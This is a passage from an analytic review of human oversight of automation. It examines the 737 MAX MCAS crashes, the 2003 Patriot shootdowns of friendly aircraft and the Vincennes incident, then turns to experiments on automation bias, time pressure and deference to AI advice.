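AIN (2022) reports the NTSB's view that the control forces would have stayed manageable if the crew had used enough electric trim before cutting its power. The recorded rates support this. The captain's switches had been moving the stabiliser about 0.2 degrees a second, so roughly another 11 seconds of trimming would have returned it to where it was before MCAS activated. He could also have trimmed this way after restoring the power, because MCAS couldn't act while he held the switch, although the higher speed might have slowed the motor. Boeing's bulletin said in a note that pilots *could* use electric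 trim before cutting the power, but the basic procedure went straight to the cutout switches and then to trimming by hand.

### The response Boeing assumed

When Boeing assessed the danger of an unwanted MCAS activation, it followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. In that time, MCAS moves the stabiliser about 0.8 degrees, a third of a full activation. On the two flights that crashed, the captains first trimmed back after 11 and 14 seconds, when the first activation had already ended.

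Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise unwanted trim, remove the extra force at once and follow the runaway stabiliser procedure if the trim continued. It therefore rated the hazard as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and requires less protection against failure.

Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, but it produced the fault by moving the stabiliser directly. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and felt the nose drop, with no stick shaker or disagreeing instruments. The NTSB criticised Boeing for leaving out the other alarms that a failed sensor would cause. The test showed how pilots responded to runaway trim when nothing else was wrong, whereas pilots in service first had to identify it among other warnings. KNKT adds that the assessment didn't account for repeated activations.

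None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. Even the successful crew took minutes, while Boeing's assessment had allowed seconds. Three flights are too few to estimate how often crews would fail. The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider all the alarms that might accompany a fault, and to develop cockpit systems that point pilots to the most urgent action.

### Automation designed to be invisible

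*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) describes two opposite ways engineers use the word "transparent". *Seeing-through* automation works so smoothly that the user doesn't notice it, while *seeing-into* automation shows the user what it is doing and why. The paper classifies MCAS as seeing-through, because Boeing wanted the MAX to feel like an older 737. Boeing had considered a light to warn of an MCAS failure, but merged it with the one for Speed Trim. Its staff also asked the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

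Skraaning and colleagues suggest that an invisible MCAS might have been acceptable if it had compared several sensors. They don't conclude that automation should always be visible. Electronic stability control in cars brakes individual wheels without the driver's approval, and it saves thousands of lives a year. Too much information can also overload people, a problem researchers have studied with reactor operators.

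Nobody expects a driver to diagnose a fault in stability control and switch it off within seconds. Boeing's safety assessment, however, relied on pilots to stop MCAS, even though the company's manuals did not tell them what they might have to stop. Designers can hide a controller that will never need an override, but if they rely on people to override it, those people must be able to see and understand it.

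A display would probably have helped the crew of Lion Air 610 most, since they never identified the problem. It would have done less for the Ethiopian crew, who found the right switches quickly but then couldn't move the trim wheel. Their difficulty was making the override work, which depended on airspeed, physical force and how far they had trimmed before cutting power to the trim motor.

### Design or airmanship

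The argument that training and airmanship were to blame begins with Lion Air 043, whose crew had never heard of MCAS but recognised a runaway stabiliser and dealt with it using an existing checklist. Albright (2019), a pilot who writes accident case studies, worries that blaming the design will obscure the need for better pilot training. The first officer of Lion Air 610 had a history of trouble in simulator checks, including with manual flying and identifying the right checklist.

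The Ethiopian crew broke one of their written instructions by restoring the power. The NTSB told Ethiopian investigators that the procedures available at the time would have allowed a crew to recover the aircraft. It wanted the official cause to include the airline's failure to prepare its pilots, according to Flightradar24. The French investigation agency's summary, *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, also lists "inappropriate" crew actions.

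Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB) officially attributed the crash to repeated and "unrecoverable" MCAS activation, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. AirInsight reports that the EAIB considered the forces on the control column physically unmanageable. Indonesia's official list of contributing factors starts with Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond, according to World of Aviation (2019).

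Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep MCAS obscure. It wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator training, an aim the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the aircraft examines at length. Minutes of a Boeing meeting, quoted by Skraaning and colleagues, include a warning that presenting MCAS as new might have "a greater certification and training impact".

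The design contributed even to what looks like the Ethiopian crew's plainest mistake, their handling of the engine power. The faulty sensor data stopped the automatic throttle from receiving valid commands, and the pilots got no explicit alert about this.

Calling the fault "unrecoverable" is too strong, because Lion Air 043 recovered and the Ethiopian captain's electric trim still moved the stabiliser half a minute before the crash. The EAIB should have given the crew's use of trim more attention. But differences in airmanship mainly explain why some crews did better than others with a fault that the design should have contained. The two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed by about 20 degrees or more on all three flights, so a computer that compared them could have kept MCAS from activating for any of the crews.

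The investigators also disagree about why the Ethiopian sensor failed. The NTSB thinks a bird probably knocked off the sensor's vane, while the EAIB stresses earlier electrical faults on the aircraft. In either case, one failed sensor was enough to activate MCAS.

### Before the MAX flew again

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA cleared it to return in November 2020. By the time of the Indonesian report, Boeing had announced that it was redesigning how the sensors fed MCAS, as Flightradar24 noted. The FAA-approved version compares both sensors and switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees with the flaps up. It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it can't trim the aircraft beyond what the pilots can control with the column alone.

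If the same sensor failed now, MCAS would not activate, so the crew would not have to override it. They would still have to fly with a false stall warning and disagreeing instruments, but the stabiliser would stay where they put it. They would also have practised in a simulator, because the FAA made that training compulsory.

The MAX still has the cutout switches and the hand-turned wheel for other trim faults. Under the revised checklist, pilots use electric trim to relieve the force on the column before they cut power to the trim motor. The checklist also includes a note that slowing down makes the wheel easier to turn. European regulators also allowed pilots to silence a false stick shaker by pulling its circuit breaker. One of the crews in Boeing's records had already done this on its own initiative, about 40 minutes after take-off.

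## Patriot missile batteries, 2003: seconds to veto a wrong classification

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. Both times the Patriot system had reported an incoming missile when there was none. The crew that fired on the Tornado had about one minute to judge that report from a symbol on a screen, while the 737 MAX pilots had minutes to work out what was wrong and could feel the aircraft pitching down.

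Both shootdowns were missed overrides and also *commission errors*, in which people act on a wrong automated instruction, as volunteers sometimes do in laboratory experiments.

### Two modes with opposite defaults

A Patriot's computer tracks the objects its radar detects and classifies each one by its flight path and other signs, including whether it answers an *identification friend or foe* (IFF) signal. This signal is a coded challenge to which friendly aircraft reply automatically.

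The battery can then engage a target in either of two modes, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot on and off since the late 1970s. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

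If training has taught a crew to authorise whatever the computer proposes, the battery will shoot at the same targets in either mode.

The logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system the United States built in the 1970s to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where there may be many friendly aircraft and mistakes are more likely. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles that arrived too fast for people to work through each step. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

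Hawley's main complaint about the automatic mode is that it was nearly all-or-nothing. Operators had few points where they could influence one part of an engagement and leave the rest to the computer.

### The Tornado, 23 March

The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait at 02:48 local time, following the published speeds and heights for returning aircraft. The battery's display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar signals, coming straight at the crew. An identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge got no response. The rules of engagement allowed self-defence, and the crew fired.

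The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. There were several ways to identify the track as friendly, but the Patriot crew could use almost none of them.

| Possible evidence | Why the crew didn't have it |
|---|---|
| A reply in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF | The Tornado's IFF had failed, probably through a loss of power that gave no warning in the cockpit |
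| A reply in Mode 1, a simpler code that all coalition aircraft used | The battery's equipment did not have the codes |
| The wider picture of air traffic | The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the US, so it reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery |
| A change in the track's flight path | The crew fired before it happened |

The crew could have obtained only the last of these on their own, by waiting. The inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the track if they had delayed. But waiting would have been the worst response to a real missile, and the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

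The computer had already used the missing IFF reply to classify the track, so the missing reply seemed to confirm the symbol but was the same evidence appearing twice. Similarly, the 737 MAX pilots had a stall warning and a low airspeed reading from the same broken sensor.

A missing Mode 4 reply was also weak evidence that an aircraft was hostile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of major fighting, and Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles, so there were roughly 4,500 friendly flights for each missile engaged. Suppose one friendly aircraft in twenty fails to answer and missiles never answer. A missing reply then lowers the odds that a track is friendly from 4,500 to 1 to about 225 to 1. This is a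 crude starting point, since most flights never headed towards a battery, but it shows how much the classification depended on flight path. The British inquiry found the flight-path criteria far too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of those Iraq was known to have.

US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents a person confirmed the engagement in semi-automatic mode. The British account, in which the crew decided and launched, fits that description. If this was such a case, the crew rubber-stamped the classification, but their procedures and equipment had left them almost no check that could have led them to refuse.

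### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted targets checked again before a battery fired. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no missile could be fired until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April, according to Hawley, interference between radar signals produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The missile's own seeker, searching for a ballistic missile, detected Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 instead.

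The standby arrangement had changed the default from firing to holding fire, but the order to get ready changed it back. If the batteries had first switched to semi-automatic mode, the launchers could have been ready without firing automatically, though an operator would have needed seconds to authorise a shot.

Central Command gave a different account in its summary, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). By this account, one battery mistook the aircraft for a missile and told the command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was aimed at it. Each report made the other crews more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched.

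The accounts disagree on whether anyone meant to fire. Hawley's is more persuasive on the cause, because Central Command's summary did not explain how so many operators mistook an aircraft for a much faster missile. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024), a study of software in military accidents, also describes "ghost tracks" that appeared when Patriot radars close to each other followed the same aircraft. If that happened here, the second battery's report was not independent confirmation, because the two radars may have produced the false missile track together.

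Crews had some reason to suspect a wrong classification, but very little time to check it. A news story in the AI Incident Database quotes Robert Riggs, a reporter embedded with a Patriot battery, as saying that operators had been seeing spurious targets labelled as ballistic missiles and wondering whether they were real.

The crew had one more chance to intervene after launch. An Army board said the tactical director had enough evidence to abort the engagement and recommended reprimanding him for not doing so. Hawley calls this hindsight and doubts that the crew knew they had fired on an aircraft. Central Command decided against disciplining anyone.

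### How expert a supervisor has to be

The general in charge of the Army's air defence school asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks that alertness is only part of the problem and that supervising an automatic battery takes more expertise than operating a manual one.

As in Bainbridge's chemical plants, the automation leaves people the hardest cases. To judge them, operators need to understand air defence, how the computer classifies tracks, and when it is likely to fail. People learn this by working through difficult cases over a long time. But the Army, impressed by Patriot's apparent success in 1991, reduced its crews' training and experience. Training consisted largely of rote drills, which Hawley says made the operators as brittle as the software, unable to cope with unusual situations.

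The other investigations support much of this. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained, but that its training had not focused on recognising false alarms. The Defense Science Board also found that operators had learned to trust the software. According to Ding, tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither fixed the fault nor taught crews about it.

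Hawley is not a neutral witness, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 draft of what became Hawley, Mares and Giammanco's *The Human Side of Automation* (2005), and the shootdowns vindicated him.

Ding objects that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to override the classification. This objection is strong for the Tornado, because an expert might have known that IFF often failed and that the criteria were loose, but would still have had to risk the crew's lives on that knowledge within a minute. It is weaker for the F/A-18, because a director who had the batteries' mode in mind would have known, without needing more time, that readying a launcher meant firing it.

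A more general objection is that missiles come too fast for careful review, and Hawley partly agrees. If dozens arrive together, operators who check each one will let some through. The Defense Science Board thought Patriot's largely automatic operation suited such heavy attacks but was a poor match for Iraq in 2003. A lone missile arrives just as fast as one in a salvo, but the whole crew can use the minute they have to check it.

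Operators had some reason to trust the computer. Of the eleven targets that Patriots engaged as missiles, nine were missiles. At that rate, an operator with no other evidence should refuse to fire only if shooting down a friendly aircraft is more than 4.5 times as bad as letting a missile through. But all nine were ballistic missiles, so this record gave operators little reason to trust the computer when it labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile.

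### Aegis and the Vincennes

The US Navy's air defence system, Aegis, offers much the same choice of automation as Patriot.

| | Patriot | Aegis | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer picks targets, person fires | Semi-automatic engagement mode | Auto SM | No launch |
| Computer picks targets and fires | Automatic engagement mode | Auto-Special | Launch |

Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army used this choice with a bias towards the machine, and the Navy with a bias towards the human. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, and can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that IFF may be faulty and recommends sending aircraft to look at a contact that doesn't answer.

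However, the same manual says that if time is short and a contact does not reply correctly, the crew must assume it is an enemy. Under that rule, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would still have treated the aircraft as an enemy.

Giving people more control over the decision didn't prevent a much deadlier mistake. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with the Aegis combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar. The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the Stark, the year before. Aegis correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacker might.

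This was closer to a harmful override than to the Patriot shootdowns, since people acted against correct data. Ding gives several possible reasons. The display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitudes from different moments, in their heads or on paper, during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had argued for adding this information. The operators may also have mistaken the falling distance for a falling altitude.

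Another possibility is that Aegis changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 without alerting anyone, and gave 4474 to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Crew members who asked about 4474 would then have received accurate data about the Navy aircraft, which really was descending, instead of the airliner. If so, it is unfair to say they simply misread a correct display.

The contrast between the services is therefore better evidence of the kind of mistake to expect than of which approach is safer. The Army's crews accepted wrong classifications, while the Navy's crew made a wrong one themselves, and a few disasters can't show which happens more often.

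In December 2024 the Navy had a shootdown more like the Army's, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Nobody died. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the investigation blamed rapid missteps, rushed training and failed equipment. The Navy also cited a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that other crew members did not challenge the mistake strongly enough.

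### What changed after 2003

The quickest response came after a Patriot shot down an F/A-18, when the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a crew to ask permission, so Hawley thinks this took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so the rule did no harm. The Air Force still had the final say over Patriot engagements when Hawley wrote in 2017.

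There is no firm evidence that the Tornado's IFF responded to any challenge during the mission. The British inquiry called for more research into how the IFF could fail and for closer coordination over the use of airspace. The commander-in-chief of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the inquiry, also recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off and that the Tornado's cockpit warn of every kind of IFF failure. Either measure could have alerted the crew to a failure, and they might then have followed the existing procedure for flying without IFF.

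The Defense Science Board called for repairs to Mode 4, safe corridors for returning aircraft, better links between Patriot and other radars, and more control for operators. It found that Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's airborne radar aircraft lacked the connections to share and match their tracks reliably, which could leave a Patriot battery "very much alone".

The Army added more oversight to the decisions that lead to a launch. Crews now train on incidents like those of 2003 and learn how to question the computer's classification. But Hawley found that the Army had not lengthened the training much, and that operators still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, crews kept making the same kinds of mistakes, especially when events departed from the script.

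## Experiments on automation bias and time pressure

Patriot crews fired on aircraft that their computer had labelled as missiles, and grid operators in Ohio assumed nothing was wrong because their alarms were silent. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka began producing both kinds of mistake in the laboratory, where they could control when the machine failed and count how often people went along with it. They called the underlying tendency *automation bias*, meaning that people use an automated cue instead of searching for evidence themselves. It can lead to commission errors, like those of the Patriot crews, and omission errors, like those of the Ohio operators.

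### Students with and without an aid

Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the basic experiment. Eighty students in a simplified flight simulation used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. A gauge stayed in the red for only ten seconds. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press.

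The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to give a needed alert six times and gave a wrong instruction six times.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid failed to announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
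| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was on the same screen.

Even so, the aided students did better overall than the unaided students, because the aid was right most of the time. A student who always followed the aid would have got 88 events right. The aided students scored almost exactly the same, even though they also had perfectly accurate instruments. The aid didn't free their attention for other work, either. They tracked the target no better than the unaided students and found the session just as hard.

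### Airline pilots and a false engine fire

Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots who were used to computerised cockpits. During a simulated flight, a message reported an engine fire while the other engine instruments gave normal readings. All the pilots who got the message shut the engine down. Afterwards, about two thirds of them remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there.

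The pilots may have been right to shut the engine down. An airliner can fly with one engine off, while a real fire can destroy it, so a pilot should shut the engine down even if a fire is fairly unlikely. But that can't explain why they falsely remembered several cues supporting the decision, when they had acted on one. An operator who tells investigators "I cross-checked it" may therefore sincerely believe it and still be wrong.

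The researchers also made some pilots accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they *felt* accountable for how they used the automation checked it against other cues more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern by comparing pilots afterwards, so it may only mean that careful pilots also feel responsible. Similarly, those of Skitka's students who said the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Telling operators that they will answer for mistakes may do little if they already think checking is the machine's job.

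### Why a second person helped little

Airliners have two pilots partly so that one can catch the other's mistakes. To test whether this works against automation bias, Skitka had 48 students do the simulation alone and another 96 do it in pairs. Individuals and pairs together averaged 1.85 missed events out of six and 3.25 wrong instructions followed out of six, and the pairs did no better than the individuals. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also report that crews and individuals were equally prone to both errors.

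If two people each miss 31% of the unannounced events independently, both will miss the same event about 10% of the time, so a pair should have missed about 0.6 events out of six. The pairs missed roughly three times as many, so they were not acting as independent checkers.

One reason is that both people had the same aid and took its silence as reassurance. Another is *social loafing*, the tendency to put in less effort when others share the task. In an earlier experiment that Skitka cites, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. The second student was also busy with 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's duties.

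The experiment therefore tested a second busy operator, and is weaker evidence about a person whose only job is to question the first. The supervisor who found the leak at Three Mile Island had just arrived, and the off-duty pilot on Lion Air 043 had no task except to watch.

Skitka tried other remedies in the same experiment. Some students were told they could check the aid's instructions, some were told they had to, and some learned about automation bias and the two errors it causes. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. Neither the word nor the order to check made a difference. Students who had learned about the bias followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for those with the ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

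This difference makes sense, because a wrong instruction gives a trained person an occasion to check. When the aid is silent, nothing prompts a check, so the person has to keep scanning the gauges. Training of this kind might have helped a Patriot crew facing a false missile, but it would probably have done less for the operators in Ohio.

### Failing to look and failing to believe

A person might follow a machine that is wrong because they never checked the other instruments, or because they checked them and still gave the machine more weight. Skitka tried to separate these explanations with written scenarios that showed participants both sources. In one, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engined aircraft after a loud bang. The computer reported that engine 1 was on fire, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students had to choose which engine to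 shut down, knowing how often each source was right.

The students averaged 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer). They usually chose the more reliable source and had no clear preference when the two were equally reliable. Two more scenarios, about a car and a reactor, also showed no general preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that commission errors come mainly from a failure to look.

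The scenarios don't fully support that conclusion. The students had no joystick to operate and no time limit, and they had a printed reliability figure for each source. Their answers show that people don't think computers are inherently more believable than gauges, but not what happens when someone glances at a contrary reading in the middle of a task and has to decide what it means.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), volunteers supervised a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers recorded which readings each person called up before accepting a diagnosis. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, some people followed it after an incomplete check, while others followed it even though they had called up all the readings they needed to see that it was wrong.

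According to Manzey and colleagues, people who looked at the contrary readings might have taken them in and discounted them, or might have looked without seeing them, as a driver can look straight at a cyclist and still pull out. Researchers can't always tell which happened from the record of what a person called up. A display that makes the raw data easier to reach would help people who don't look, but not necessarily those who look without seeing.

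Trust learned from experience affects how much people check an aid's advice. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, a failure of the aid changed people's behaviour more than a run of correct diagnoses did. Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, studied how trust affects the decision itself, using a task in which people judged whether aircraft were on course to conflict. People with an aid were more accurate than unaided people when the aid was right and less accurate when it was wrong. A computational model of their choices and response times suggested that advice from a less reliable aid affected how people weighed what they saw, while advice from a highly reliable aid pushed them directly towards a response.

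These mechanisms can work together. After a machine has been reliable for a long time, people check it less, and when they do check, they expect to find that it is right. People discount contrary evidence without automation too, but automation gives them an initial answer to defend. The crew at Three Mile Island had no automated adviser and still explained away a hot pipe for two hours.

### What time pressure does

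Results are mixed on whether people depend more on automation under time pressure. One would expect them to, because checking the machine takes time and attention. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Rice and colleagues (2008) that found greater dependence under time pressure, and work by Rieger and Manzey that did not.

Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, had people screen X-ray images of luggage, with either 4.5 or 9 seconds for each image. Some worked alone, some with a highly reliable aid and some with a less reliable one. People with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have by itself. Time pressure never improved performance, which suggests that hurrying didn't make people defer much more to a good aid, since that should have raised their scores.

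When the aid gave its advice before people had inspected the image, time pressure lowered performance as much with an aid as without one. When the advice came afterwards, time pressure hurt only the unaided group. People in a hurry may have relied somewhat more on this later advice to make up for what they had missed, but it is impossible to tell from the scores alone.

Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance more directly. They asked 28 pathology professionals, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the same people judged the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing.

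In 38 of the 560 judgements made with the AI (about 7%), an expert who had been right at first changed to a wrong answer after receiving wrong advice. In 29 others, an expert corrected a wrong first answer after receiving right advice. The AI still brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average.

The risk for an expert who is right and gets wrong advice must be higher than 7%, because the 560 judgements include all those where the AI was right or the expert had been wrong to begin with. But people who estimate the same image twice will sometimes give answers on different sides of 25% even without advice. No group repeated the task unaided, so the AI may not have caused all 38 reversals.

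There were 19 such reversals with the countdown and 19 without, but the average error in these cases was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that time pressure made the errors worse without making them more common. With so few cases and such varied errors, however, the gap is only about 1.35 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

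The evidence that the countdown increased reliance on the AI is stronger. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI's estimate and 1 means adopting it completely, the experts averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

Rosbach and colleagues think the effect of time pressure may depend on the task or context. Differences in task plausibly explain some of the split in results, but not all of it, because Rieger and Manzey got different patterns from one luggage task just by moving the advice. Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers count. In the pathology study, the same people doing the same task relied more on the AI under time pressure by one measure, but did not reverse right answers more often. An expert who moves from 40% to 34% because of wrong advice, for example, has relied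 on it but is still on the right side of the threshold.

These experiments suggest that time pressure moderately increases the weight people give to advice but doesn't always produce more wrong decisions. None of them reproduces an emergency, though. A luggage screener with 4.5 seconds knows the task and has just done it many times, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to make a decision they had never faced before, and believed their own lives depended on it.

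### Raising the stakes

People might be expected to check more carefully when a mistake matters more. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, tested this with 52 online volunteers, who diagnosed a made-up disease in X-rays of virtual creatures. They judged 40 images alone and then again with an AI that was right on 28 of them. In the low-stakes group, the disease was mild and a good score earned a £1.50 bonus. In the other group it was life-threatening, treatment was invasive, and participants believed they would start to lose a £4.50 bonus if they scored below 90%. (Everyone got the full £4.50 in the end.)

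The high-stakes group took longer to decide with the AI but were no more accurate. On the images the AI got wrong, they gave more wrong answers than the low-stakes group, a small to medium effect.

Johnson also looked at cases where the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. The typical low-stakes participant switched to the AI's answer 61% of the time when it was right and 58% of the time when it was wrong. In the high-stakes group, both figures were 67%. Neither group could tell good advice from bad to any useful degree. If anything, higher stakes made people readier to accept both kinds of advice, but neither difference between the groups was statistically significant.

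Taking longer to answer helped only when the stakes were low. In the low-stakes group, taking one standard deviation longer roughly tripled participants' odds of keeping a right answer despite wrong advice. In the high-stakes group, Johnson's estimates imply that extra time made almost no difference ($3.09 \times 0.32 \approx 1$). The estimates fit this reading better than the paper's own, which is that these participants deferred more to wrong advice the longer they took.

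This was a small study, and both groups rated the task as highly important, so the high-stakes group may not have felt much more pressure than the other. Skitka's reactor scenario suggests that a preference for shutting down can also affect whether people follow the computer. The computer and the gauges disagreed about whether the core was overheating, and 61 students chose whether to shut the reactor down. They shut it down 68% of the time when only the computer indicated overheating and 69% of the time when only the gauges did. The preference for shutting down was stronger when wrongly keeping the reactor running could release radioactivity.

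High stakes may therefore make people more likely to follow whichever source prompts action. They would then defer more to a machine's alarms and more readily override its all-clear signals. Both responses can be sensible when inaction is the more dangerous mistake, but for a Patriot crew, acting meant firing a missile.

### When following the machine is reasonable

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, conclude that automation bias persists with new AI tools and that evidence of it has accumulated in work with generative AI. They add that its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. They describe an experiment with 2,784 participants, which appears to be the one in *Bias in the Loop*. Participants in that study checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports, and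 were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably.

Bengio and colleagues define automation bias as relying *too much* on automated outputs, which raises the question of how much would be right. Suppose the machine is wrong with probability $q$, an uncaught error costs $L$, and a check costs $k$ and always reveals the error. Checking is worthwhile only if

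$$qL > k$$

The aid in Skitka's experiment gave a wrong instruction about 6% of the time, so checking was worthwhile if an error was more than about 17 times as bad as the effort of a check. For a controller that is wrong once in a thousand times, the error would have to be more than 1,000 times as bad. An unbiased person who skips checks that aren't worth making will still repeat every mistake the machine makes. The effect of effort in *Bias in the Loop* is also what one would expect if people sensibly weighed whether a check was worth the effort.

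Even a perfectly rational person who always checks the evidence will follow some wrong advice. For example, a luggage screener might be right 84% of the time alone and have an aid that is right 93% of the time. If half the bags contain a knife and the screener's mistakes are independent of the aid's, the screener does best by overriding the aid only when their own impression is strong enough to outweigh its better record. They would then be right about 95% of the time, but would still follow the aid in about 61% of the cases where it was wrong. Skitka's students followed a similar share of the wrong instructions they received, 65%. But their instruments were never wrong, so only the time and effort of checking them could justify following those instructions.

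*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* compared people using a 93%-reliable aid with the best performance statistically possible, and again found that they fell short. In experiments, people make errors both by failing to override bad advice and by overriding good advice. When people with a highly reliable aid do worse than the aid alone, as was common in Rieger and Manzey's experiments, the most likely reason is that they rejected too much good advice.

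To test whether people check too little, an experimenter has to set the time or effort a check takes and the penalty for an error, then record how much people check. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, measured search by tracking how much of each image people uncovered before deciding. If the effort and penalty were known, a researcher could compare such a record with the amount of searching that would have been worthwhile. Skitka's students were given no stated penalty for a mistake, so their errors show how much the aid hurt their performance on those events, but not that they were wrong to rely on it.

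The clearest evidence of automation bias comes from people who follow the machine even after calling up a reading that they know to be accurate and that contradicts it. Some of the volunteers studied by Manzey and colleagues did this, although following the machine no longer saved them the effort of checking. Quicker checks would help operators who skip them for good reason, but these volunteers needed a display that made the contradiction hard to miss.

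## Control-room experiments on showing what the automation is doing

Designers have long recommended transparency, which means showing operators what the automation is doing and why, to help them rely on it when it is right and step in when it is wrong. Some of the most realistic tests were run in simulated nuclear control rooms. Licensed crews did better when displays showed what individual automatic devices were doing, but not when displays showed the work of an automatic agent that carried out whole procedures.

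### Full-scope simulators

A full-scope simulator models the whole plant, so an operator who closes a valve sees pressures and temperatures change elsewhere as they would in a real plant. Many of the experiments described here took place at HAMMLAB, a laboratory in Halden, Norway. Crews there run a simulated reactor while researchers film them and play colleagues out in the plant.

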